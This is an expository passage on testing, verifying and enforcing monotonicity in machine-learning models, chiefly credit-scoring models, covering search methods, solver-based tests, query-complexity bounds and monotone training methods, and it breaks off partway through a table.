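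These are good results, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers required the correct direction to have a utility above a threshold and the others to have little or none. A trained credit model might have several bad directions of similar size, or a dip so narrow that only a few directions cross it.

### Loans, road signs and reoffending

The main loan experiment compares equally accurate models to help choose between them. The German data cover 1,000 applications, with seven numeric features and 13 categorical ones. Inouye and colleagues used only the numeric features because monotonicity isn't well defined for unordered categories. They trained a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a deep neural network, all with a test accuracy near 62%. For each model, they then searched the single-feature curves of 100 randomly chosen applicants for the least monotonic one. The worst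 curves of the two tree-based models were nearly monotonic, while the neural network's worst curve was far from monotonic.

These results give a lender choosing among the three a reason to prefer the trees, which the accuracies alone didn't give. But an earlier draft of the paper is less favourable to trees in general: it tested five models, including a random forest and a single decision tree, and described only gradient boosting as nearly monotone. The random forest's good result may therefore depend on details such as tuning or the choice of applicants.

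All three models also predict poorly. Seventy per cent of the applicants in the German data were good credit risks, so unless the researchers balanced the test data, a lender that approved everybody would be right about 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the models. Curve shape is a reasonable way to choose between equally accurate models, but here a lender might do better to reject all three.

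A second experiment looks at what happens when a bank starts lending to a different kind of customer. Inouye and colleagues trained a neural network on 884 loans above 1,000 German marks and tried it on the 116 smaller loans. Its accuracy was 80% on the large loans and 76% on the small ones, and its worst curves looked about equally nonmonotone in both groups. They take this as a reason for confidence in using the model more widely. (The main text calls the groups high-income and low-income, but the appendix shows that the split was by loan amount.)

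That confidence seems premature. The worst case could be no worse among small loans and still be unacceptable in both groups. The search also had fewer than a seventh as many starting points among the small loans, and a maximum over fewer applicants tends to be lower, so the model could behave worse on small loans in general even if the two maxima are about equal.

Inouye and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of German road signs, reaching 97% test accuracy. They then altered a picture of a stop sign by rotating, blurring, brightening or desaturating it, or by changing its contrast. Rotation produced the least monotonic curve. The model failed to recognise the sign when it was partly rotated, but recognised it again when it was almost upside down.

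They suggest that the model detects a white horizontal region and doesn't use the letters, since the word STOP still forms a white band when the sign is upside down. They didn't test this, for example by blanking out the letters, but it would explain the recovery. Changing saturation and contrast together had the least effect on the model, which suggests that it doesn't use colour either.

For road safety, the danger lies in the detector's failure, and its recovery mainly helps to explain that failure. A model that stopped detecting the sign at a slight rotation and never recovered would be no safer, but its curve would be perfectly monotone, so a tester who ranked sign detectors only by monotonicity would prefer it.

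The program can also use other utilities. In an experiment on predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend, Inouye and colleagues compared the model's curve with the curve it produced when they changed only the person's race. The effect of time served on the risk score depended on race, and the gap between the curves changed sign. Both curves could be monotone and still differ in this way, so finding the least monotonic curve would not necessarily reveal the problem.

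### The true worst case may be larger

If the program finds a bad curve, the fault is real, because anyone can put the same inputs into the model and get the same scores. But a worse curve may exist even if the one it finds is nearly monotone, so the maximum nonmonotonicity it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum.

The loan experiment is limited by its use of only 100 starting applicants. If one applicant in 100 has a badly shaped curve, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is under 10%. Using all 1,000 applicants in the data would show whether any of them has such a curve, but future applicants could still have one.

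The program can also miss a fault in the curves of an applicant it does check. It evaluates each curve at a limited number of points, so a narrow dip may fall between them, and when several features change together it tries only some of the directions. This makes comparisons between models uncertain too. The trees may have looked better than the network partly because their worst curves were harder to find, although the choice of direction can't have been the reason, since only one feature changed at a time.

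A tester can improve the search by repeating it with new applicants and finer grids. If the largest utility keeps growing, the search hasn't found the worst case yet. If it stops growing, that is some evidence that the search has found the worst case, but not proof.

### "Least monotonic" does not mean "most wrong"

Inouye and colleagues motivate their measure with a loan score that should increase with income, but they define H as the set of all monotonic functions, which normally includes curves that never rise as well as curves that never fall. A score that drops steadily as income rises therefore has a utility of zero, which the program treats as perfect.

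The appendix also points to this reading. It describes a test function made of two waves and a set of straight-line terms, and states that "sinusoidal functions are indeed less monotonic than linear functions", without distinguishing rising lines from falling ones. The README for Inouye and colleagues' code lists a "LeastMonotonicUtility" for directions in which the model is nonmonotone, and it does not specify increasing or decreasing either.

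The difference is large for the curves used so far. The table takes curves A and B from the comparison of measures and gives their squared distances to the closest curve in each version of H, along with those of the two applicants above:

| Curve | H holds all monotone curves | H holds only curves that never fall |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant, steady rise | 0 | 0 |
| Curve A, one dip | 0.005 | 0.005 |
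| Curve B, drop at the end | 0 | 0.00512 |
| Second applicant, steady fall | 0 | 0.064 |

If H contained all monotone curves, the program would pick curve A as the worst of the four. If H contained only nonfalling curves, it would instead pick the second applicant, whose utility is almost 13 times as large. The nonfalling curve closest to this applicant's scores is flat at 0.54, and the scores differ from it by up to 0.16.

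Fitting the dotted line takes only a small change to the code. *Isotonic regression*, a page in the documentation for the widely used Python tool scikit-learn, describes a fit that never falls by default and a setting that reverses the direction. Another setting, "auto", chooses the direction from the rank correlation in the data. A tester should avoid "auto" here because it would give the second applicant a falling fit and hide the reversal.

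Sareen, Hafiz and Adamson (2022), in *Towards Optimal Partial Dependency Plots*, adapt the method by using a comparison curve that never falls and weighting each part of the plot by the amount of data nearby. On the German data, their program identified a random forest's curve for credit amount as nonmonotone. But they score the average curve, so their version would give the two applicants a utility of zero. They also use a rising comparison curve for every feature, which is wrong for features like months overdue.

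Restricting H to nonfalling curves isn't enough for a search over directions, because a direction and its opposite describe the same line. A healthy curve that rises with income falls when the program traces it from high incomes to low ones, so the program could report it as the worst curve in the model.

Directions that change several features at once cause another problem. Suppose a score rises by 20 points for each extra $1,000 of monthly income up to $5,000, with no change above that, and falls by 10 points for each extra $1,000 of debt. The score never moves against the expected direction in either feature. But if income and debt rise together in steps of $1,000, the score gains 10 points per step until income reaches $5,000 and loses 10 points per step after that. The original method would flag this curve because it rises and then falls, although a lender would have nothing to fix.

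To look only for reversals, the tester should leave out features without an expected direction, such as age in many credit models, and flip the sign of those that should lower the score. The program can then search for

max over x₀, v ≥ 0 and s < t of f(x₀ + s · v) − f(x₀ + t · v).

The condition v ≥ 0 means that features can change only in the applicant's favour, so any positive result is a reversal. This version also replaces the squared distance with the largest drop. If several features change at once, the tester can change them one at a time to find which ones lower the score. Allowing several to change is still useful because two drops of 0.05 in separate features could add up to a drop of 0.10 for someone whose income and savings both rise.

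## Testing a model for pairs that break the expected order

The search for the least monotonic curve ranks reversals by size. A tester may first want to know whether a model has any reversals, and finding one violating pair shows that it does.

The tester makes up an applicant, changes one or more features in the direction that should help the applicant, leaves the rest alone, and runs the model on both versions. Each test case therefore takes two queries. Unlike a test of accuracy, this test needs no repayment records, which take months or years to arrive and never exist for people the lender refused.

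Building the second input from the first works best, because two applicants drawn separately will almost never match on every feature that must stay fixed.

### Random pairs and spread-out pairs

The simplest way to choose pairs is at random. In *property-based testing*, a programmer writes a rule that a program's output should satisfy, and a tool generates inputs until one breaks the rule or the tool reaches a limit. For monotonicity, the rule is that the second score must be at least as high as the first. Sharma and Wehrheim used the Python tool Hypothesis for this, with a limit of 1,000 test cases per model.

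Random testing works well when reversals are common, and they often are. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) reports that, in each of ten models, between 0.61% and 35.45% of 10,000 random points showed monotonicity violations. Even at 0.61%, 1,000 random cases have about a 99.8% chance of including at least one violation.

Random draws leave gaps in some places and clusters in others. *Adaptive random testing* is meant to spread the draws more evenly. Sharma and Wehrheim's version starts with 100 random pairs. It then draws 50 candidates, measures how far each one is from the nearest pair already chosen, and keeps the furthest one. It repeats this until it has 1,000 pairs.

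This requires a distance between pairs, not just between points. For pairs (x, x′) and (z, z′) with midpoints m and k, they use

½ · |E(x, x′) − E(z, z′)| + ½ · E(m, k),

where E is the ordinary straight-line distance. Two pairs are far apart if one is much longer than the other or if their midpoints are far apart. For example, a pair that raises income from 20 to 30 has length 10 and midpoint 25, and a pair that raises it from 60 to 64 has length 4 and midpoint 62. The distance between them is 3 + 18.5 = 21.5.

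The formula ignores which feature changes. If one pair raises income by 10, another raises savings by 10, and they share a midpoint, the distance between them is zero. The method would therefore treat the second pair as a duplicate, even though it tests a different feature. Because different pairs can have zero distance between them, the distance isn't a true metric, although the paper describes it as one.

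Choosing 900 pairs this way takes about 25 million distance calculations, but testing them requires no more queries than testing 900 random pairs. The larger drawback is that neither method uses the model's answers on earlier pairs to choose later ones.

### Verification-based testing

Sharma and Wehrheim proposed a method that does use the answers. It relies on an *SMT solver*, a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either returns values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. A solver can't work on a black-box model, so the method trains a decision tree to imitate the model and runs the solver on the tree:

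```
data = inputs, mostly random, with the real model's answers
repeat until about 1,000 pairs have been tried:
    train a decision tree on data
    ask the solver for a violating pair in the tree
    vary that pair to get more candidates
    if there are no new candidates: stop, nothing found
    for each candidate pair:
        run the real model on both inputs
        if the real model breaks the order too: stop, report the pair
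        add to data any input where tree and model disagree
```

The bank's tree from the first section can serve as an example. It has four rules, which divide contracts at 10 and then incomes at 30 for short contracts and at 50 for long ones. To find a reversal in contract length, the tester writes these four rules out twice, once for each input, and adds three conditions:

contract₁ ≤ contract₂, income₁ = income₂, loan₁ > loan₂.

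Their solver, Z3, returned the violating pair from that section, an income of 30 with contracts of 9 and 10. So far, this shows a violation only in the tree.

Now suppose that the real model is a neural network that gives high loans on short contracts only from an income of 40 upwards. The test might continue like this:

| Income | Contracts | Loans from the tree | Loans from the network | Result |
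|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 and 10 | high, medium | medium, medium | not confirmed |
| 30 | 8 and 10 | high, medium | medium, medium | not confirmed |
| | | | | retrain the tree with the network's answers |
| 40 | 9 and 10 | high, medium | high, medium | confirmed |

The second row comes from varying the solver's search. Retraining is slow, so the method collects several candidates before it abandons a tree. It can forbid a value that the solver has just used, such as a first contract of 9, and run the solver again, which tends to produce close neighbours of the same pair. It can also reverse one of the yes-or-no conditions that led an input to its leaf, which forces the solver into a different branch.

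In the bank's tree, reversing a condition never yields a second pair, because every reversal in contract length crosses the same boundary at 10. That may be fairly typical. In experiments that used each kind of variation alone, forbidding values generally produced a higher share of real violations under weak monotonicity, while reversing conditions produced a higher share under strong monotonicity, where the two inputs can differ in every feature.

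If the solver proves that the tree has no violating pair, the method stops. The proof covers only the tree, so the real model may still have reversals that the tree does not reproduce.

### The evaluation on 90 models

To compare the three methods, Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine algorithms on each of ten public datasets, which ranged from 205 to 32,561 cases. Eight of the algorithms were ordinary. The ninth was LightGBM, an open-source library for gradient-boosted trees, with constraints that should have made its models monotone. They ran each method ten times on each model and averaged the results.

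| Algorithm | Models | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Random forests | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Four other ordinary algorithms | 40 | 33 | 28 | 22 |
| LightGBM with constraints | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total with a reversal found | 90 | 68 | 58 | 42 |

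Nobody knew beforehand which models were monotone, so these counts can't be turned into detection rates. But they include no false alarms, because each method ran the real model on every pair it reported.

The verification-based method missed nine models that at least one of the others caught. Together, the three methods found reversals in 77 models, including 75 of the 80 ordinary ones. All nine misses came from two datasets, ERA and ESL, on which the models were inaccurate even on their training data (below 62%, and below 30% for ERA). Sharma and Wehrheim think that the decision trees generalised differently from the models there and so copied them badly. Since a confirmed pair is never a false alarm, the only drawback of running all three methods is the extra time.

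In a two-class logistic regression, a reversal should be easy to find because it means that a feature's weight has the wrong sign for every input. Yet property-based testing found reversals in only six of the ten models, against eight for the other methods. One likely reason is that the tests compared predicted classes, not underlying scores, so they counted a reversal only if the pair fell on opposite sides of a class boundary.

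Random pairs probably also miss faults because they can raise several features together. In the dataset on high incomes, a random pair usually raises age, working hours, capital gains and education at once. If the model has a fault only in age, the other three may raise the prediction enough to hide it. The solver can hold those three fixed, which random draws of numeric features rarely do. Testers who rely on random pairs should probably raise only one feature in at least some of them.

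The verification-based method was also the fastest of the three and tried the fewest pairs before it found a violation. For twenty-seven models, it never had to retrain the tree. However, the count of pairs makes the method look slightly better than it is. The count leaves out the queries used to train the first tree, which matter to an outsider who pays for each query but matter little to a lender with the model on its own computer. It also includes seven models for which the method stopped immediately, with zero failed attempts, because the first tree was already monotone.

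### The LightGBM models

The two LightGBM models with reversals were trained on car data. Their violating pairs seem to have been rare, since neither random method found any and the verification-based method had to retrain its tree an average of 35 times for one model and 18 for the other.

Sharma and Wehrheim don't trace the cause. The software may have constrained the score for each class, while the testers checked the predicted class. A model with several ordered classes may calculate a separate score for each class and return the class with the highest score. If a longer contract raises the score for "medium" more than it raises the score for "high", the loan's predicted class can fall from high to medium even though both scores rose.

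LightGBM's developers have changed the constraints since then. In *Less restrictive monotone constraints*, CharlesAuguste (2019), a contributor, complained that the software enforced them too strictly, which made models less accurate. The release notes for a trial version of 3.0.0 list a less restrictive method, and version 3.1.0 added another. The documentation now calls these methods "intermediate" and "advanced", and the original "basic" method is still the default. None of these changes was a response to the two faulty models, so they don't show that those models would be monotone today.

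*Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly* (maurever, 2020) documents a definite failure in LightGBM. The user plotted rising predictions from a model that was constrained never to rise. The model predicted a quantile, in this case the value that 40% of outcomes fall below. A maintainer confirmed that constraints fail for this training objective and some similar ones because LightGBM recalculates the value at each leaf separately after growing a tree. Version 3.1.0 disabled constraints for those objectives, according to its release notes. This bug probably doesn't explain the two faulty models, which predicted classes.

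The constraints still have documented gaps. LightGBM can fit a small linear formula at each leaf instead of a constant, but according to its documentation, it doesn't enforce the constraints when fitting those formulas. A model trained with both options on could therefore produce reversals even though it is supposed to be monotone. A lender should test the finished model, in the version and with the settings it will use, rather than assume that switching on the constraint was enough.

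The same method can test requirements other than monotonicity if the tester gives the solver different conditions. Sharma and Wehrheim suggested trying fairness next. *MLCheck* (2021) is a later tool for property-driven testing of machine learning models.

### What a clean test leaves open

A confirmed pair proves that the model has a reversal, and anyone with access to the model can check it with two queries. A test that finds no such pair doesn't prove that the model has no reversals.

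Suppose that violations make up 1 in 10,000 of the pairs a tester might draw. Each random pair then misses them with probability 0.9999, and the chance that 1,000 pairs all miss is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

So a test of that size would pass the faulty model about 90% of the time.

| Share of pairs that are violations | Chance that 1,000 random pairs find none | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
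|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 300,000 |

Scoring 30,000 pairs takes very little time on the lender's own machine, so there is no good reason to stop at 1,000 there.

The shares in the table also depend on how the tester draws the pairs. A fault that affects only people with incomes just above 3,000 and at least four loans may appear in 1 in 100,000 pairs spread evenly over all possible inputs, but in 1 in 500 pairs built from real applications. The verification-based method can find rare violations without drawing so many pairs, as it did with the two LightGBM models. Its chance of missing a violation depends on how well the tree copies the model, so no simple formula gives that chance.

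### How many queries are enough?

Computer scientists have studied a version of this question for more than two decades in a field called *property testing*. They usually consider a function with n inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, such as a model that approves or refuses applicants based on n yes-or-no answers. With 20 questions there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and with 40 there are about a trillion, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

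Property testing makes the task manageable by relaxing the requirement. A function is *ε-far from monotone* if making it monotone would require changing its output on at least a share ε of all possible inputs. With 20 questions and ε = 1%, that means changing at least 10,486 decisions. The tester must accept a monotone function and reject an ε-far one, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for a function that has some reversals but isn't ε-far from monotone.

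For a fixed ε, the best known method needs about √n queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that no method can do much better. For any constant c > 0, there is an ε for which every tester needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries, even if it chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The best previous lower bound was about n^(1/3).

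The proof builds on an older idea of constructing two kinds of function that are hard to tell apart. Random rules divide many of the inputs into regions, and in each region one secret feature decides the output. The output equals that feature in the monotone kind of function. In the other kind, the output is the opposite of the feature, which creates a huge number of reversals. To notice the difference, a tester must query two inputs in the same region that differ in the secret feature. Changing many features at once makes it more likely that the secret one is among them, but it also tends to move the input out of the region. Testers can get around part of this obstacle in the older constructions, and Chen and colleagues prevent that by nesting the divisions several levels deep.

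These results describe how the number of queries grows and leave out constants. For a credit model with 24 yes-or-no features, √n is about 5, but five queries are too few to test a model. The guarantee is also much weaker than an applicant might want. It establishes only that the model is probably within 1% of a monotone one, which still allows some breaches of the rule, and Wang and Gupta hold that even a single breach wrongs the person it affects.

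Another problem is that the 1% counts every possible form equally, while real applicants are not spread evenly over the forms. A model could be close to monotone by that count and still treat many actual applicants wrongly. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) discuss the case where distance depends on an unknown population that the tester can only sample. The number of queries then grows exponentially with n. They also prove that a tester allowed to abstain when the population isn't evenly spread still needs at least 2^k queries, where k is about n^(1/4). Real populations have more structure than the worst cases in these proofs, so a lender's task may be easier, but the √n result doesn't guarantee anything about the lender's own applicants.

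*Testing Monotonicity of Real-Valued Functions on DAGs* (Yoshida, 2026) studies numerical scores on a fixed list of cases, some of which should score at least as high as others. A long-known method needs about √(n/ε) queries, where n is the number of cases, not features. Yoshida shows that for some lists, no tester that chooses all its queries in advance can do much better.

The square root arises because a tester can compare each score with many others. Suppose a list of 10,000 forms contains 100 violating pairs, with no form in more than one pair. A random sample of 1,000 forms has about a 1% chance of including both forms in any given pair, so on average it contains one complete violating pair. Those 1,000 queries allow nearly 500,000 comparisons, whereas 1,000 queries used on separate pairs allow only 500. If the lender owns the model, it can score all 10,000 forms and find every violating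 pair in the list, but a new applicant's form could still form a violating pair with one of them.

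## Proving that no reversal exists, and training models that cannot reverse

A lender that owns its model knows every weight in its neural network or every split in its trees. Besides testing pairs, it can therefore give a solver the whole model, rather than a decision tree that imitates it. If the solver proves that no violating pair exists, the proof covers the real model for every input within the ranges the lender specifies.

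### One hidden unit

Many neural networks consist of *ReLU* units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Apart from this switching, everything in the network is linear. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, therefore give each unit a variable z, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's sum s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output h must satisfy

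h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u · z, h ≤ s − l · (1 − z).

Suppose that t is monthly income in units of $10,000, running from 0 to 1, and that the unit's sum is t − 0.6. The conditions become

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t − 0.6, h ≤ 0.4z, h ≤ t − 0.6 + 0.6(1 − z).

The unit's output h can't be negative. When z = 0, the unit is off and h can't exceed zero either, so h is zero and the constraint h ≥ t − 0.6 holds only for incomes up to $6,000. When z = 1, the unit is on and h must equal t − 0.6, which is possible only for incomes of $6,000 or more.

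Now let the model's score be f = 0.3 + 0.5t − 0.8h. The solver takes two incomes t₁ ≤ t₂, writes out the conditions for each, and looks for the largest value of f(t₁) − f(t₂):

| Unit at lower income | Unit at higher income | Possible incomes | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | both up to $6,000 | 0 |
| off | on | one on each side of $6,000 | 0.12 |
| on | on | both from $6,000 | 0.12 |
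| on | off | both exactly $6,000 | 0 |

The largest drop is 0.12, from a score of 0.60 at $6,000 to 0.48 at $10,000. If the weight on h were −0.4 instead of −0.8, the largest drop would be zero in all four rows, and the solver would have proved that the score never falls. In a model with more features, both copies share the other features' values and the solver chooses those values too, so its answer is the worst-case nonmonotonicity over the whole set.

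To certify a network, Liu and colleagues check its slope, which takes only one copy. Once every unit is on or off, the slope is a fixed number, here 0.5 − 0.8z, and the solver looks for the lowest slope that any input can produce. (This check can raise a false alarm if two units switch at exactly the same income, because the solver may turn on only one of them. It can't overlook a reversal.)

A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so the solver can't try them all. It first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a slope no higher than the true minimum. If that slope isn't negative, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit on and one with it off. It bounds the slope in each case, drops any case that can't contain a reversal, and repeats the process with the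 rest. Liu and colleagues needed less than four seconds for networks with 100 units in the first layer, on a computer with 48 cores. They consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 on/off variables.

Searching for the largest violating pair can take much longer. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) needed 48 minutes for this search on one feature of a model that predicts cars' fuel economy.

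Liu and colleagues also show why plotting one person's curves isn't enough. They trained a network to predict reoffending, with a penalty for reversals, and expected its risk score to rise with each of four counts of past offences. For one person, all four curves showed no reversal. But the solver found an otherwise identical record, with no more offences of any kind than that person's, that got a higher score. If you change the counts one at a time to get from one record to the other, at least one step must be a reversal, but that step starts from a record that isn't on any of the person's four curves.

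### How hard the proof can get

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given feature is *co-NP-complete*. A violating pair is a short proof that a network has a reversal, but nobody knows a way to give every monotone network a similarly short proof that it has none. A method that was fast on every network would also yield fast methods for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

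The argument starts from a logic puzzle, a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether any set of true-or-false values satisfies them all. Wurm builds a ReLU network g(x) with outputs between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere if the puzzle has no solution and reaches 1 if it has one. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1, and defines

score = max(0, g(x) − t).

If the puzzle has no solution, the score is always zero, so it is monotone in t. If some x solves the puzzle, the score for that x falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. Anyone who can tell whether the score ever falls can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. Wurm notes that the result was already known for ReLU networks from work on checking rules extracted from them. The new proof needs only ReLU units.

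This result describes the worst case. Trained credit models aren't built to encode logic puzzles, and the four seconds reported by Liu and colleagues suggest that small models are often manageable. But each added unit can double the number of combinations, so in the bad cases a faster computer can handle only a few more units. Wurm also shows that the check is as hard as proving that a network's output stays within set limits, so existing verification software can handle both. Networks with smooth units, such as sigmoids, are at least as hard to check and probably harder.

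For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into blocks of two and prove that each block is monotone, which makes the whole network monotone. A monotone network can still fail this check, since two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing one, so they train the network in a way that encourages every block to pass. Language models have vastly more units than these networks, which makes an exact check impractical, so testers have to search for violating pairs instead.

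### Checking trees one at a time

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) applies a solver to models of earthquake damage. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The models predict whether the ground slid sideways more than 0.3 metres from groundwater depth, slope, distance to the nearest open edge (such as a river bank) and peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking in multiples of gravity (g). Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.

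Kumar's main model adds up 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. The solver took less than a second to find a case in which raising the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted log-odds of damage by 0.15.

Kumar then trained a model with monotonicity constraints. Proving that this model had no reversal in shaking took 480 seconds, because the solver had to compare two copies of all 100 trees. Checking the trees one at a time proved the same thing in 0.6 seconds in total. This works because if no tree's output falls when shaking increases, the sum can't fall either.

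This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as two small trees show:

| Shaking | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.42 g | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.42 g or more | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The second tree's output falls, but the sum rises. Boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so an unconstrained model could easily contain trees whose output falls and still be monotone overall. If a tree fails the quick check, the lender has to run the slow one. The quick check suits constrained models because the software imposes the direction inside every tree. This check would probably have caught LightGBM's bug with quantile predictions, though not a fault that appears only when software turns several class scores into one predicted class.

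Another of Kumar's rules shows that a solver can find breaches that ordinary testing misses. The rule forbids predicting damage at sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge if the shaking is below 0.35 g. Testing a grid of 1.6 billion points found no breach, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed the breaches because they lay in a strip five metres wide and its points were about 16 metres apart.

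A proof applies to the real software only as far as the solver's conditions match it. XGBoost, the library Kumar used for the trees, stores numbers at limited precision, whereas the solver's arithmetic is exact. Kumar rounded the inputs and thresholds as XGBoost does and ran every violating input through the real model.

The constraints made the models much less accurate. Kumar also tested a generalised additive model with added terms for pairs of features:

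| Model | Constrained features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | none | 82.5% |
| Boosted trees | groundwater depth, distance, shaking | 69.3% |
| Additive model | none | 80.1% |
| Additive model | shaking | 70.5% |
| Additive model | all four | 67.2% |

Since 58% of the sites had no damage, a model that always predicted "no damage" would be right about 58% of the time. Constraining the trees therefore removes more than half of their accuracy gain over that baseline.

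The constrained trees also still break rules that monotonicity doesn't cover. Kumar requires that the model never predict damage where groundwater is deeper than five metres, but the trees predict it at 5.014 metres. A constraint on direction can make the predicted risk fall as groundwater gets deeper, but it can't set how low the risk must be at a given depth.

### Building the direction in

Constrained trees are a common way to guarantee that a score never moves in the wrong direction as an input rises. With income, for example, the training software rejects any split that would give higher-income applicants a lower score, and it limits later splits so that they can't reverse that order.

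A *lattice* is a table of scores with interpolation between the entries. Here is one with two features:

| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High income | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Someone halfway along both features gets the average of the four entries, 0.475. The score can't fall as either feature rises if every entry is at least as high as any neighbour with lower income or savings, so training has to enforce four inequalities. With 20 features, the table would need over a million entries, so practical versions combine many smaller tables.

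An older method for neural networks is to forbid negative weights. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, explains its main weakness. A ReLU unit is flat and then rises, so adding such units with positive weights produces a curve that never flattens. The network can't learn a score that climbs quickly at low incomes and then levels off, the shape many lenders would expect. Tan uses S-shaped units instead, and cites a 2025 construction by Sartor and colleagues that overcomes the limit by alternating which side of the units is flat.

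Tan's own model handles payment histories. It reads a customer's exposure xₜ in each month, such as a card balance, and keeps two running figures:

eₜ = α · eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ), mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ)).

The first figure is a running total in which older months count for less, and the second is the worst month so far. The functions g₁ and g₂ never decrease as their inputs increase, and neither does the function that turns the two figures into a risk score. A higher balance in any month therefore can't lower the risk score.

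Such a model can still respond freely to inputs the rule doesn't cover. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, a second paper from October 2026, Tan (2026) lets unemployment and house prices change how heavily past exposures count. The guarantee still holds because the borrower's exposures don't affect these weights. Tan trained on Fannie Mae mortgages issued up to 2005 and tested on those from 2007 to 2009. Adding the new scores raised AUC by 0.015 to 0.021, whereas adding the same economic figures as ordinary columns lowered it by 0.002. The gain on Freddie Mac mortgages was smaller, at 0.006 to 0.013.

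*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) subtracts one monotone network from another, f = g − h. The result can rise and fall, but it is easy to bound. When income rises, g can't fall, so f can drop by at most the increase in h. A lender could calculate this limit for any applicant by running h twice, at the lowest and highest incomes. If h ignored income, f would be monotone in income but could still rise or fall with the other features.

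The limit may be loose, because different pairs of networks can produce the same f. In one of the researchers' examples, a curve rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its largest drop is 1. One pair gives a limit of 2 for this curve, and another gives exactly 1. The researchers therefore train the networks to keep such limits tight. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary networks in most of their tests, but the tests used mathematical functions and physical systems, not credit data.

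### Penalising reversals, then certifying

Liu and colleagues allow weights of either sign and discourage reversals during training. At each step, the program calculates the model's slopes at 1,024 random inputs and minimises

prediction error + λ · average of max(0, −slope)².

The solver then checks the finished network over every input in the range, including any narrow reversal that the random inputs can miss. If the network isn't monotone, the researchers multiply λ by ten and train again. They also aim for slopes slightly above zero, because otherwise the lowest slope always ended up just below zero.

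One test used about 419,000 loans for training and 70,212 for testing. The predicted risk of default had to rise with bankruptcies and the debt ratio, and fall with credit score, income and length of employment.

| Method | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained boosted trees | not given | 63.7% |
| Network without negative weights | 8,502 | 65.1% |
| Deep lattice network | 29,949 | 65.1% |
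| Penalise and certify | 8,502 | 65.2% |

The three networks are effectively tied, since an accuracy of 65% on this many loans has a standard error of nearly 0.2 points. All four methods produce monotone models, so the comparison doesn't show how requiring monotonicity affects accuracy. The new method can produce models that a ban on negative weights would exclude. In one certified network, 43% of the paths from the constrained inputs to the output had a negative overall sign, but the positive paths always outweighed them.

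### Correcting the score and retraining

Sivaraman and colleagues leave the trained network alone and correct its scores as it makes them. The *upper envelope* gives each applicant the highest score that the model would give at their own income or any lower one. The *lower envelope* gives them the lowest score at their own income or any higher one. For curve A from the comparison of measures, the corrected scores are:

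| Income (thousands) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Upper envelope | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Lower envelope | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Both envelopes are monotone, but they can lead to different decisions. For the woman who corrected her income, the upper envelope would give at least 640 at $3,200, so she would get the loan. The lower envelope would give at most 625 at either income, so the lender would refuse her both times. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. A lender might prefer the upper one as fairer, because it never gives people a lower score than the original model would have given them at a lower income.

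Each correction takes one solver query, which adds only a few seconds because one side of the pair is already known. The search over all pairs takes 48 minutes. With several constrained features, the solver has to vary them together. Suppose the model gives a score of 1 to people with low income and low savings, and 0 to everyone else. Correcting one feature at a time would raise the score to 1 for people who are high in one feature but leave it at 0 for people who are high in both.

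The researchers also use the violating pairs for retraining. For each training case, the solver finds the inputs that violate the order most, and the program adds them to the data. In classification, the added inputs get the same label as the original case. In regression, the added inputs and the original case get the average of the model's predictions for the whole group. This reduced the number of violations on test data by 62% on average but usually didn't remove them all, so a guarantee still requires an envelope.

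| Prediction and constrained feature | Original error | Envelope only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
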